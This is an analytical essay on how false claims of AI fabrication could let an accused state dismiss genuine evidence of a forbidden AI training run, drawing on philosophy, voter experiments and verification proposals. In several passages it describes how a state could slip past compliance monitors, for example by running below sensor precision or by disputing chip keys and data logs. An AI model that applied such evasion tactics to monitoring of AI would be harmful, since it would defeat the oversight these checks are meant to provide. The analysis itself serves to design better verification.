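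Nearly all the damage to the evidence's credibility comes from the forgery rate the audience assumes, and the audience may have settled on that rate before State B denied anything. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, examines people who mistake truthful material for AI fakes without being prompted. An accused government facing such an audience benefits from the liar's dividend without issuing a denial.

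A denial can still do harm if it changes the listener's estimate of the forgery rate. It may remind a listener who had not thought about fakes that they exist, or it may offer a specific reason for doubt, such as a letterhead that the ministry stopped using years ago. A specific reason is real evidence, unlike a bare claim that a computer wrote the memo, because innocent governments will find genuine flaws in forged papers more often than guilty ones will find them in authentic papers.

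If one forged memo really does appear for every ten innocent states, 56% is the correct estimate, and a careful government will hold it even though State B is guilty. The audience is mistaken only if it has the forgery rate wrong, for instance if it assumes 10% after a run of alarming news stories when the true rate is 1%. Better information about forgery rates can correct that mistake, but when forgeries really are common, only better evidence will help.

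### A second item, and who could have made it

Suppose the leaked log of computing jobs also surfaces. Assume that it too has a 50% chance of leaking from a guilty state and a 10% forgery rate, and that anyone who might forge a log has no connection to anyone who might forge a memo. Of the 100 guilty states with a leaked memo, 50 will also have a leaked log. Of the 80 innocent states with a forged memo, only 8 will also have a forged log. The estimate rises to 50 out of 58, or 86%, which is most of the way back to its level before AI forgery became a concern.

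If one forger could have made both items, that calculation fails, because someone who has invented a memo can also invent a log to go with it. Suppose the forger adds a log half the time, as often as a real leak would include one. Then 40 of the 80 innocent states have both items against them, and the estimate is 50 out of 90, or 56%, so the second item doesn't change it. If the forger always adds a log, all 80 innocent states have both items, and the estimate falls to 50 out of 130, or 38%, because forged files then include a log more often than real leaks do.

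Easier fabrication can make any single item more likely to be forged, and it can also help one person forge a whole set of items that support each other. The accuser's best answer to doubts about a single item is to bring more evidence, but if the whole set could be forged, extra evidence is less useful unless it comes from a source the forger could not reach.

How much AI raises the chance that a given item is forged probably depends on who could have made it. A forged memo appears only if somebody wants to frame State B, can make the memo, and can get it into the right hands. AI changes the second condition. A large intelligence service could forge a ministry memo long before computers could write one, and was held back by the risk of being caught and the lack of a reason, so its forgeries may be no more common now. A lone activist or a small firm with a grudge used to lack the skill, but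 can now make such a memo with AI. The forgery rate should therefore have risen most for anonymous items that could have come from anybody. Tom Sorell's *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) makes a related point about faked pictures, that whether people believe them doesn't depend only on technical quality.

### What philosophers think recordings have lost

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. He follows Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, in treating a signal as informative to the extent that it changes how probable things are. This is close to the calculation about the memo. A video of a bribe is strong evidence if such videos hardly ever exist without a bribe, and weaker evidence as fakes become more common. Genuine videos therefore carry less information even if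 no fake ever fools anyone.

*Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (Axios, 2019) summarises Fallis's view that people trusted video partly because faking one used to take a great deal of money and time, whereas anyone could make a false statement or a misleading sketch. In a popular essay, *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis adds that people have limited time and need some sources they can rely on without much checking. Video was almost as good as being there. Someone who has to check every video loses that convenience, even if the checks always succeed. Under an agreement on AI, the extra checking would be hardest for governments with few analysts.

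Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, thinks the loss is of a different kind. Most of what we know comes from what other people tell us, and she argues that recordings keep those people honest. A tape can show that someone lied, as when an Oval Office recording proved that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to obstruct the Watergate inquiry. People also speak more carefully when they know that somebody may be recording, and Rini thinks this effect matters more.

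She gives a Japanese example from 2018. Junichi Fukuda, a senior finance official, denied harassing a reporter, who then released a recording. He replied that he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard it through his own body. The public didn't believe him and he soon resigned. A few years later he could have said that software had cloned his voice.

Rini calls the public controversy that follows such a claim a "backstop crisis", whichever side people end up believing. In 2020, she imagined a tape emerging late in that year's American election campaign on which Donald Trump seemed to collude with Russian intelligence. She admits that she would doubt it herself, although she did not admire Trump and thought him capable of it, because so many people would have had a motive to fake it. After a few such episodes, she expects people to trust recordings no more than ordinary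 testimony. A recording, like a painting, would be only as reliable as the person who made it, and could no longer settle disagreements between witnesses.

If she is right, State B benefits before anyone accuses it. A manager who fears that a colleague will record a meeting may refuse to discuss a forbidden training run. He has less to fear if his government can plausibly dismiss the recording as fake.

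#### Why Photoshop did not do this already

Rini takes seriously the objection that people still believe one another despite having known for decades that photographs can be faked. She replies in part that video grips people more than stills do, and that machines can produce so many fakes that audiences give up trying to identify them. She also thinks video has helped sustain trust in photographs, because people ask to see video when a still looks odd.

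For compliance evidence, the speed of fabrication matters most. In 2016 a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign answered that not one of more than a hundred journalists and cameras present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, shot from different angles, showing him do it. The videos were convincing because nobody could have faked two matching ones overnight. Rini expects that advantage to disappear once people know that a forger can produce new footage on demand. In the memo example, the advantage was the difference between 86% and 56%.

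#### Habgood-Coote's reply

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks that both the fear and the proposed remedies rest on a mistake about why recordings were trustworthy. Rini treats watching a video as something like seeing for oneself, without relying on anybody. Habgood-Coote says that viewers always relied on the people who design cameras and who take, edit and publish pictures, under shared rules about what is acceptable. He compares recordings to a thermometer, which is only as good as the practices for making and maintaining it. Another philosopher, Dominic Lopes, had already observed that digital editing did not ruin news photography, because editors and colleagues treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it.

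On this view, deepfakes break the rules, but people have always broken them by cutting footage misleadingly or changing its speed. Deepfakes therefore make an already imperfect practice less reliable. Habgood-Coote contrasts this view with Rini's claim that recordings will change from one kind of evidence into another, and notes that Fallis, too, describes only a change of degree.

Habgood-Coote's historical evidence is good. In the 1860s William Mumler sold photographs of ghosts, made by exposing a plate more than once, and in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph after that. In 1871, after the Paris Commune fell, the photographer Eugène Appert produced scenes of its atrocities. He photographed the real streets, posed actors separately, pasted on the heads of actual Communards and labelled the results with dates and names. The prints sold widely, and in the 1930s a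 historian still took them for unretouched photographs of staged events. American newspapers also altered pictures routinely. According to the historian Andie Tucher, whom Habgood-Coote follows here, this changed after journalists began to define themselves by their commitment to fact and "fake" went from a neutral word for a technique to an insult.

If trust in photographs recovered because a profession took responsibility for them, the forgery rate depends partly on institutions, which can lower it. That is encouraging for anyone designing an agreement on AI. But the change Tucher describes took decades, and some newspapers were still printing composite pictures in the 1920s. The method also requires a way to punish people who cheat. An editor can dismiss a photographer, but an intelligence service that fabricates a memo about State B answers to its own government, and an anonymous source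 answers to nobody. Habgood-Coote's account therefore applies better to records that identifiable people make under rules than to leaks.

He also argued that good deepfakes were hard to make because they needed many images of the target, skill and a lot of computing power. That is much less true now, but his argument about social practice does not depend on it.

Habgood-Coote also raises the possibility, in a footnote, that recordings never had the special role Rini gives them, and that people may check all their sources, including testimony, against one another. Losing one good source would then be a setback rather than a disaster. The IAEA did roughly this when it compared Iran's disputed papers with procurement and travel records.

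Paloma Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, agrees with Fallis that deepfakes may well make false positives (videos of things that never happened) more probable, but argues that the threat might still be negligible. She draws on the study of animal signals for a richer account of how signals carry information. The memo example shows how she could be right. If the forgery rate rose tenfold from 0.01% to 0.1%, the memo would still leave a neutral government more than 99% sure. A tenfold rise from 1% to 10%, however, would lower the estimate from 93% to 56%.

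The philosophers therefore agree on the direction of the change. They disagree about whether to worry, largely because they differ on how high the rate will go and whether anyone can bring it down again. Argument alone will not settle this, because it depends on what audiences believe. Researchers have begun to measure that, but so far only in disputes about politicians.

### Experiments with voters

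The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read a text account, and some watched a short video. In the two experiments that included video, the text was a transcript of the clip, so both groups received the same words.

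The researchers then randomly assigned participants to different responses from the politician. In the comparison group, he did nothing. Other participants read a statement, written by the researchers, claiming that the story was false. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. It was partly modelled on Bashar al-Assad's remark about an Amnesty International report: "You can forge anything these days." The other version blamed political opponents and invited supporters to rally round. Participants then said whether they believed the story, whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and whether they trusted the media.

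Pooling four of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that false claims about text stories raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when they attacked opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the story and heard no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who heard either false claim. Support also rose among members of the opposing party, though generally by less than among the politician's own.

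The claims mostly failed against video. In the first experiment, neither the attack on opponents nor the appeal to uncertainty raised support. Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly in November 2022 with 4,432 new people. This time the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations even after video, while the appeal to uncertainty again had no effect. They offer several explanations, but nobody can tell which of them made the difference. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The second round also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different company.

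The researchers point to a flaw in their comparison of text and video. The politician claimed that the video was a deepfake but said only that the text story was untrue. People may find it easier to believe that a report is wrong than that somebody went to the trouble of fabricating a film, so part of the gap may come from the wording of the denials.

#### Belief and support

The obvious explanation of these results is that the false claims made people doubt the story. They probably did, but the evidence rests mainly on one question in one experiment. In three of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues found no significant change in belief, although support had risen. They suspected that their question was unclear about what people were supposed to believe, so in the fifth experiment they asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. Of those who heard no reply, 44% thought so,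 compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that read false claims.

Some of the extra support may come from voters who believe the story but like a politician who fights back. Encouragingly, false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, although so few participants trusted the media to begin with that trust could not have dropped much.

#### Compared with an apology or a plain denial

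The most important comparison for State B is in the third experiment, which 2,996 people took in October 2021. They all read a text account, after which the politician apologised, denied the story without mentioning misinformation, or claimed that it was misinformation. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, while the plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology. But the difference between the claim of misinformation and the plain denial was only 0.06, which could be due to chance.

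Comparing the claim of misinformation with silence measures the value of denying at all, which politicians have enjoyed for centuries. Comparing it with a plain denial comes closer to isolating the liar's dividend, and the result there is inconclusive. Belief in the story was slightly lower after the claim of misinformation than after the plain denial, by 0.08, but this difference also fell just short of the usual standard for significance. Schiff and colleagues suggest that liars may gain no more today than they used to, or that plain denials may also have become more effective because everyone now has fakes in mind. The second explanation fits the Bayesian calculation, in which a higher forgery rate helps any denial, whatever its wording. Testing it would require a similar audience that had never heard of convincing fakes, and no such audience remains.

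In the second experiment, the gain disappeared among participants who read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. The gain had been only about 0.08 and barely detectable, so this is weak evidence that corrections work. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Viorela Dan (2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which faked videos of a scandal damaged an innocent politician and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. Faked text did no substantial harm, and whether the faker had used AI or ordinary editing made no difference. Her participants believed fakes, while those in the American experiments doubted true reports, but both results are consistent with audiences giving video more weight than text.

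#### Newer evidence on video

The 2021 and 2022 experiments came before convincing video generators were widely used, so their reassuring result about video is the one most likely to be out of date. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues suggest that false claims about video may become more persuasive as people become more aware of deepfakes.

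A later German experiment supports them up to a point. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Half then read a statement from the politician calling the video a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and 3.0 when they apologised, which is a very large effect. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

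The comparison makes lying look better, however, because an apology confirms that the politician misbehaved, and people naturally think less of a leader who admits it. The experiment didn't test silence or a plain denial, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the mention of deepfakes. Grohmann and colleagues did estimate that about a sixth of the gap came through the belief that the video was fake. The sample was also small, young and mostly students.

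Participants rated the video from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. Those who read one politician's apology gave an average rating of 4.1, so they were undecided on average even though he had accepted that the video was real. They may have suspected that somebody had slowed the clip down, an old way of making people sound drunk. Even so, they seem to have assumed that forgery was common before anybody denied anything. Those who read the other politician's apology gave an average of 3.3.

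Grohmann and colleagues collected their answers in early 2024, so this evidence also predates the video tools of 2025 and 2026. It suggests that video no longer protects an accuser as well as it seemed to in 2021, but it can't show how well a false denial would work now.

### Would governments and inspectors react like voters?

The participants in these experiments were members of the public giving an immediate opinion of a politician who had embarrassed himself. An analyst at a verification body has weeks to assess a denial, colleagues to consult, and, probably most important, other evidence to check it against.

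The neutral government with the 20% prior might also have satellites of its own. Suppose they have recorded heat from the undeclared site that the government considers twenty times as likely if State B is cheating as if it is not. That evidence alone raises its estimate that State B is cheating to 83%. The memo then raises the estimate to more than 99% if the government puts the memo's forgery rate at 1%, to 96% if it puts the rate at 10%, and to 89% if it puts the rate at 30%. Raising the forgery rate from 1% to 10% therefore lowers the final estimate by about three points, compared with 37 points when the government had no other evidence.

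A false denial can also persuade professional analysts. An analyst who knows what forgers can do may expect more forgeries than a newspaper reader would, especially when a memo comes from a rival's intelligence service. She also knows how her own government collected its pictures, but has to trust others about the origin of theirs.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a false claim of fabrication can help the accused at the International Criminal Court even if the judges don't believe it. A commander who says that a recording of his voice is a clone can delay the trial, force an expensive contest between experts, lead the judges to give the recording less weight, and provide his supporters with something to repeat. This is a legal argument, and nobody has measured these effects. But a council deciding whether to inspect State B would face the same tactics,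 with fewer rules for limiting them.

Many participants in the American experiments seem to have gone on supporting the politician without changing their minds about what he had said, and governments may behave the same way. A government that buys State B's energy or depends on its loans might privately think the memo is real and still welcome a respectable reason to vote against an inspection. Proof that the memo is authentic would not change that government's interests, though it would make the excuse harder to use in public.

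Many other governments have no satellites over State B and no stake in the quarrel. They are more like the participants in the German experiment, who knew nothing about the politicians they were judging, than like partisan Americans. They would have staff to study the file, but much of what convinced the experts would be secret, so the accuser, like State B, would be asking them to take its word. A fact-check could help if it came from a body they trusted, but that is harder to arrange between hostile states than in a survey. A council member with its own record of the site might be 96% sure, but sanctions would also need governments that have only the memo, and they would still be 56% sure.

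## Which evidence of an AI violation is easiest to dismiss?

Governments without satellites over State B would have only the evidence the accuser chose to show them, so it matters which kinds State B could most easily call fake.

How easy evidence is to dismiss depends mostly on how little effort a stranger would need to fake it convincingly, and on whether anyone besides the accuser and the accused can return to the original or repeat the observation. By these two tests, the main kinds of evidence about a training run rank roughly in this order.

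| Evidence, easiest to call fake first | What it can show about a run | Who has the original | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked log of computing jobs | Number of chips, dates, size of the run | The accused state | Nobody without access to its computers |
| Leaked memo, source unnamed | Plans and orders | The accused state | Anyone with records of the people and purchases it mentions |
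| Intercepted call or message | Who gave the orders, and what they knew | The accuser's intelligence service | Another service that caught the same call |
| Readings from chips or devices beside them | Amount and kind of computing at declared sites | The verification body | Both sides, if they vetted the devices together |
| Employee who testifies in person | Whatever the employee saw | The employee | Whoever may question the employee |
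| Satellite image of a site | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | The satellite's operator | Any other satellite operator |

No experiment has compared these kinds of evidence, so this ranking is based on argument. The ranking also covers only claims that evidence is forged. State B could easily call a witness a liar, but AI does little to make that accusation more believable.

The table's order is a problem for an accuser, because the evidence that is easiest to dismiss is also the most informative about a training run. The job log at the top can show how many chips were used to train a model and for how long, which is what a cap on training limits. The satellite picture at the bottom is the least informative, since it shows only a roof and some fans.

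Most research on checking AI agreements doesn't address which evidence is easiest to dismiss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside AI chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully built, could establish compliance on its own. They compare methods by the chance of detecting a violation, false alarms, protection of secrets, speed and cost. A verifier could detect State B's run and still lose the public argument about it, but their criteria don't include whether a finding would convince a government that had no part in making it. They do note that intelligence is "harder for third parties to verify".

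### Records that only one side holds

The software that runs a data centre usually records when each computing job started and ended and which chips it used. State B's log might show a thousand chips working on one job for twelve days, long enough to reach the proposed cap. But the log is a text file, and the accuser has only a copy. The original is on State B's computers, where State B can edit or delete it. State B's spokesman can say that a chatbot could have written the copy in a minute. Experts who examine the file will find little to settle the matter, because a forger could have learned the correct format and real logs also contain mistakes.

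A purely digital record held by one party is the weakest evidence because it has no author to question, nothing physical to test, and no second copy that a neutral party received at the time. If State B produced a log showing that its chips had spent those twelve days forecasting the weather, the accuser would have just as good a reason to distrust it. A log can be somewhat harder to dismiss if the machine signs and time-stamps it as it writes, but a leaked text file has no such protection.

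Under an agreement, a verifier could test a log by repeating some of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a registry of what their chips have done. The verifier re-runs a sample of the listed jobs on computers that both sides trust, then checks that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This requires the code, the data and saved results, so nobody can test a leaked log this way without State B's help.

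The accuser can strengthen the case by comparing the log with evidence from outside the computer. Suppose the log shows the machines idle on two of the twelve days, and a satellite that measures heat found the site cool on the same two days. There are 66 ways to choose two days out of twelve, so a forger who had never seen the heat readings would have about a 1 in 66 chance of matching them. In the earlier example, a leaked item with a 10% forgery rate raised the neutral government's estimate of State B's guilt from 20% to 56%. A match like this would raise it to about 99%.

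That figure holds only if the forger could not see the readings. If they came from the accuser's own satellite, the accuser's intelligence service could have written the log to fit them, and a third country that suspects the service would learn nothing from the match. The readings need to come from an operator that the accuser doesn't control. The heat might also be too faint to measure daily, especially under cloud. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling, a thousand chips draw 1.5 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary factories. A much larger run would be easier to follow.

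Unlike a log, a leaked memo can show intent. It may record who approved the run and whether they knew that it broke the agreement. It cannot show that the run took place, because the ministry may have cancelled the plan. State B holds the original, if one exists, and can call the leaked copy a forgery, as Iran did with its nuclear file, and add that AI wrote it. The memo is still slightly harder to dismiss than the log because it mentions people, meetings and purchases that other governments may be able to check against their own records, as they did with Iran's file.

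An intercepted call can also reveal intentions. The accuser's intelligence service has the only recording, and State B would say that software had cloned the minister's voice. Easy voice cloning probably helps State B less here than it would in denying an anonymous file, because only a capable intelligence service could plausibly claim to have tapped a ministry's telephones. The best rebuttal would be a recording of the same call that another country's service had made independently.

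Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States, since each has an interest in doing so. That interest is a better reason to expect violations to be noticed than to believe a particular accusation, because a rival also has some reason to accuse a state that has done nothing wrong.

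In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that a state acting alone can reliably learn what computations another state is running. They think spying and satellites can reveal the other state's broader activity, such as its investment in chips and electricity. If they are right, an accuser without inspectors will often have to rely on the kinds of evidence that the accused state can most easily deny.

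### Witnesses

AI can imitate a witness on a screen, but not one who answers questions in person. When an employee of State B meets officials of the verification body, State B has to attack the employee's motives. It can say that a foreign service paid or threatened him, or that he has a grudge against his employer. Some of these claims will be true of honest witnesses. But the claims also invite questions about motive and opportunity, which a claim of AI fabrication avoids.

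Large AI projects create many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Those workers might notice an undeclared data centre, as might staff at chip and electricity suppliers.

Speaking up safely is harder, because encrypted messages don't help an employee whose office has cameras or whose computer the state has already compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the agreement require relevant staff to regularly visit a building that the verifier guards. They would all stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had talked. An employee could read the state's confidential declarations about her project there and say whether they matched what she knew, without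 having to smuggle out a document that State B could call a forgery.

Rewards would encourage people to come forward but might also encourage them to make false allegations. Baker and colleagues would pay only after someone independently confirms the allegation. That guards against false allegations but doesn't help when a true one can't be confirmed.

Baker and colleagues don't claim to know how well such programmes would work. A determined state could confine the project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and that group could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering. Hiding a witness's identity also makes the testimony much weaker. Software can fabricate an entire video of a witness with a blurred face and an altered voice, so this kind of testimony belongs near the top of the table. If the verification body has met the witness in private and vouches for him, other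 governments are relying on the body's reputation.

### Devices on the chips and beside them

Readings from the chips could provide almost as much information as a log and be harder to deny. But no country yet has the equipment to verify an international agreement this way. The equipment would also cover only declared sites, and State B's run took place at an undeclared one.

The first version uses features inside the chip. A chip with "secure boot" is meant to start only with approved system software, which could record each job and sign the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the chip. State B's obvious reply is that someone stole the key. Scher and Thiergart identify the same danger in a related proposal for chips to report their location. Anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

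State B could cite published research. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel listed 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related products from Intel and its competitor AMD. State B could add that an American company designed the chip and may have built in a way to make it report falsely. To answer this, the verifier would have to scan a random sample of chips and compare them with the design, which the manufacturer would have to disclose. If the security turned out to be faulty, the chips might have to be replaced, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million would cost $120 billion.

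The second version leaves the chips unchanged and attaches separate equipment. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between machines, and sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design, inspect the manufacturing, take random units apart and seal the rest so that tampering shows. State B would find it hard to call these readings forged, because it would have approved the device, watched its installation and kept it in its own building. It could claim that somebody tampered with the device later, but examining the seals could test that claim.

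The cost is partly in hardware, since the most precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, and so millions of devices. Harack and colleagues class the regulation of computing in data centres as unverifiable today. They think that, given a serious effort, a scheme with purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked could be working within a few years.

Sensors can also miss small violations. The methods in Baker and colleagues' survey are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the cap that Scher and colleagues proposed for MIRI. Suppose State B has a declared data centre with 100,000 chips and diverts 1,000 of them, or 1% of the site's output, to a forbidden run for twelve days. If the sensors can estimate computing only to within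 5%, the readings will look normal and State B won't have to deny anything.

Protecting trade secrets weakens the evidence in another way. A state will not let foreign inspectors copy its models, so Baker and colleagues would have the equipment release very little, perhaps only a pass or a fail. An outside government would then see the word "fail" but have nothing to examine for itself. Publishing exactly how the test works would help persuade that government, but it would also help State B cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret, but State B would probably claim that the verifier had cheated in the secret part.

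To deal with undeclared sites, Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips rather than search for hidden data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to detect, many small sites can now train a model together, and few companies make the chips. If the factory's, shipper's and buyer's records show that 2,000 chips entered State B and its declared sites contain 1,000, State B has to explain the gap. It could call all the records forged, but companies in several countries hold them. If State B is innocent, it can easily prove it by showing inspectors the missing chips. Chips that left the factory before tracking began are a serious weakness in this plan.

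### Satellite images after the Iran war

Satellite images were the hardest AI evidence to deny until several events in 2026 weakened them. They show a real site, and the company or government that owns the camera can say when it took the picture. But they have never shown much about a training run, because even a visible data centre gives little sign of what its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues include aerial, satellite and infrared images among the methods that can only supplement the six layers, because a state can hide a data centre underground or in a building that looks like something else.

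Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that satellite pictures had been "kind of a safe bet" for checking an event because they were hard to fake. People faked them during the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes before-and-after pictures that the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted as proof that Iran had destroyed American radar equipment in Qatar. Researchers found that the picture, which millions of people had seen, was an altered 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in exactly the same places before and after the supposed attack.

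AFP's other examples show how investigators catch such fakes. One image carried meaningless coordinates and SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's AI tools add to their images. When images appeared to show the airport terminal in Niamey, Niger, on fire, the satellite company Vantor compared them with its own pictures and found the terminal intact. Vantor, then called Maxar, had supplied the pictures that refuted Russia's account of Bucha.

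During the same war, genuine pictures became harder to get. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth-observing satellites, lengthened its delay on releasing detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks. Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders. The Federation of American Scientists later reported that Planet had withheld Middle East imagery in the spring at the request of the Trump administration. Planet's denial and this report can both be true if the request came after the denial.

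A two-week delay is longer than the twelve days State B needs. It would matter little for cooling units, which stay on the roof for years, but it could hide lorries unloading chips or fans running on particular days, which would connect a building to a run.

#### A day of synthetic images in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, which many investigators use to check photographs. Users could zoom in on a place and describe the image they wanted. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, among other things, and told NPR that the tool refused none of his requests. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (NPR, 2026) describes how NPR journalists used the tool to make images of a fire on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and a flood at the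 US Capitol.

The test closest to arms control was by Matt Korda, who found a field of Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite images in 2021. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), he published a picture of a real Russian silo beside one he had generated and asked readers to tell them apart. A row of cooling units at a data center would presumably be no harder to fake.

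Google withdrew the feature on 31 July and said it would work on stronger safeguards. It said the generated pictures carried a watermark. According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), it also said they never appeared in the main version of Google Earth for others to see. Korda wrote that researchers had quickly disproved Google's assurance that anyone unsure of an image could check it for the mark. Even a perfect watermark would identify only fakes made with Google's tools, so a picture without one could be genuine or made with other software.

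The tool probably had little direct effect on the number of forgeries, because it was available for about a day and the fakes from the war show that people could already make such images with a little more work. Its effect on denials may last longer, because a government can now point out that Google once offered fake satellite pictures at the press of a button. Godin and Korda both expect governments to call real images fake more often. Korda doubts that fake satellite images would start a war by themselves or fool another country's military intelligence. He worries about outside analysts and the public, who would also be State B's audience.

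Fakes can even discredit a true accusation. According to NPR, genuine satellite pictures later showed that the American base in Bahrain had been damaged, though not in the way the fake images showed. If an enthusiast published an invented picture of State B's site, State B could expose it and claim that the accuser's genuine picture was also fake.

#### Photographing the site again

The accuser's best reply is that the site is still there to be photographed again. Glaser (2023), in *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, a set of slides from a Princeton workshop, points out that one group of Planet's satellites could pass over a place up to twelve times a day, and that some planned networks could return every 20 minutes. He includes six Planet images from three or four days in August 2018, showing Russian bombers coming and going at the Engels air base. To keep up a false account of State B's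 roof, a forger would have to control every operator that might photograph it, now or later.

This reply is weaker if all the operators answer to one government. Planet and Vantor are separate companies, but both are American, and both restricted pictures of the same region during the war. If Washington were State B's accuser, State B's friends could dismiss confirmation from either company. A matching picture from an operator in a country friendly to State B would be more convincing than several from American operators.

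Korda warns that a government might ask a company under its influence to quietly alter images of a site, because blurring them would attract attention. He says a Dutch company once sold the Federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. State B could offer a similar image as proof that the roof is bare. Korda's remedy for ordinary censorship would work here too: find the same place on another platform, preferably one in a different country. State B could also remove the cooling units after the accusation, so that new pictures matched its denial. Archived images from several operators would then matter more than new ones.

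### What the accuser cannot show

The checks described so far assume that the accuser will say where its evidence came from. Often it can't, because the details an outsider needs to verify a memo (who copied it, from which computer and when) would also help State B's security service identify the source.

The text of a memo can be enough to identify who leaked it. If five officials received it, there are few suspects, and a careful ministry may have given each of them slightly different wording. The accuser can protect the source by publishing a summary or blacking out the details, but that removes the names and dates that other governments could have checked. If the accuser publishes an intercepted call, State B learns which telephone to stop using, and a published spy satellite picture reveals how much the satellite can see.

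State B can exploit this by demanding the originals, as Iran did. If the accuser supplies them, State B may find the leak. If the accuser refuses, State B can say the accuser has no proof, as Russia did over its 9M729 missile. A false accuser would also say its evidence was too secret to show, so it is sensible for a neutral government to give secret evidence little weight, even when the accuser is telling the truth.

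Some accusers therefore say nothing. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that states hesitate to reveal a violation if doing so would expose what their intelligence services can do or lose them a military advantage later. Secrecy can also keep a government from rebutting a charge, as in an example from an Economist article reproduced in Glaser's slides. In the 1960 presidential campaign, which he won, John Kennedy accused the Republican administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower had strong evidence from the Corona spy satellites that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but he kept it secret because the satellites were so valuable.

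The conflict between protecting sources and proving a violation is mildest when anyone can see the violation from outside. The article in the Texas National Security Review argues that agreements are easier to reach over things a state can observe without the other side's consent, because monitoring them reveals nothing new. For example, the Economist article describes how a student, Decker Eveleth, found 120 missile silos under construction in western China in 2021 by searching commercial satellite images. Nobody had to protect a source, and other analysts could look at the same desert. A training run is mostly invisible from outside, so accusers would have to choose between protecting their sources and proving their case more often under an AI agreement than under one on silos.

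An accuser with secret evidence has a few options. It can show the full evidence to the verification body alone and let the body announce a conclusion. This protects the source only if the body keeps secrets, and persuades only governments that trust it. A better method, where it works, is to use the secret evidence to find evidence the accuser can publish. If an intercepted call mentions a valley, the accuser can buy commercial satellite pictures of the valley and publish those. State B may suspect that a secret source prompted the search, but it can't be sure. The accuser can also decide that the violation is dangerous enough to justify losing the source. That decision is easier when the source is a wiretap than when it is an employee who still lives in State B.

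### State B's three items

State B has the best chance of dismissing the log, a slightly worse chance with the memo, and a poor chance with the image. The accuser should therefore start with the image. If an operator that State B's friends trust has its own picture of the cooling units, the claim that the image is forged will fail within days. State B would then probably say that the units serve a weather centre. Its earlier denial would look suspicious, since a state with an innocent weather centre would normally have said so at the start. But governments also lie about lawful military sites, so the false denial is only moderate evidence of a forbidden run.

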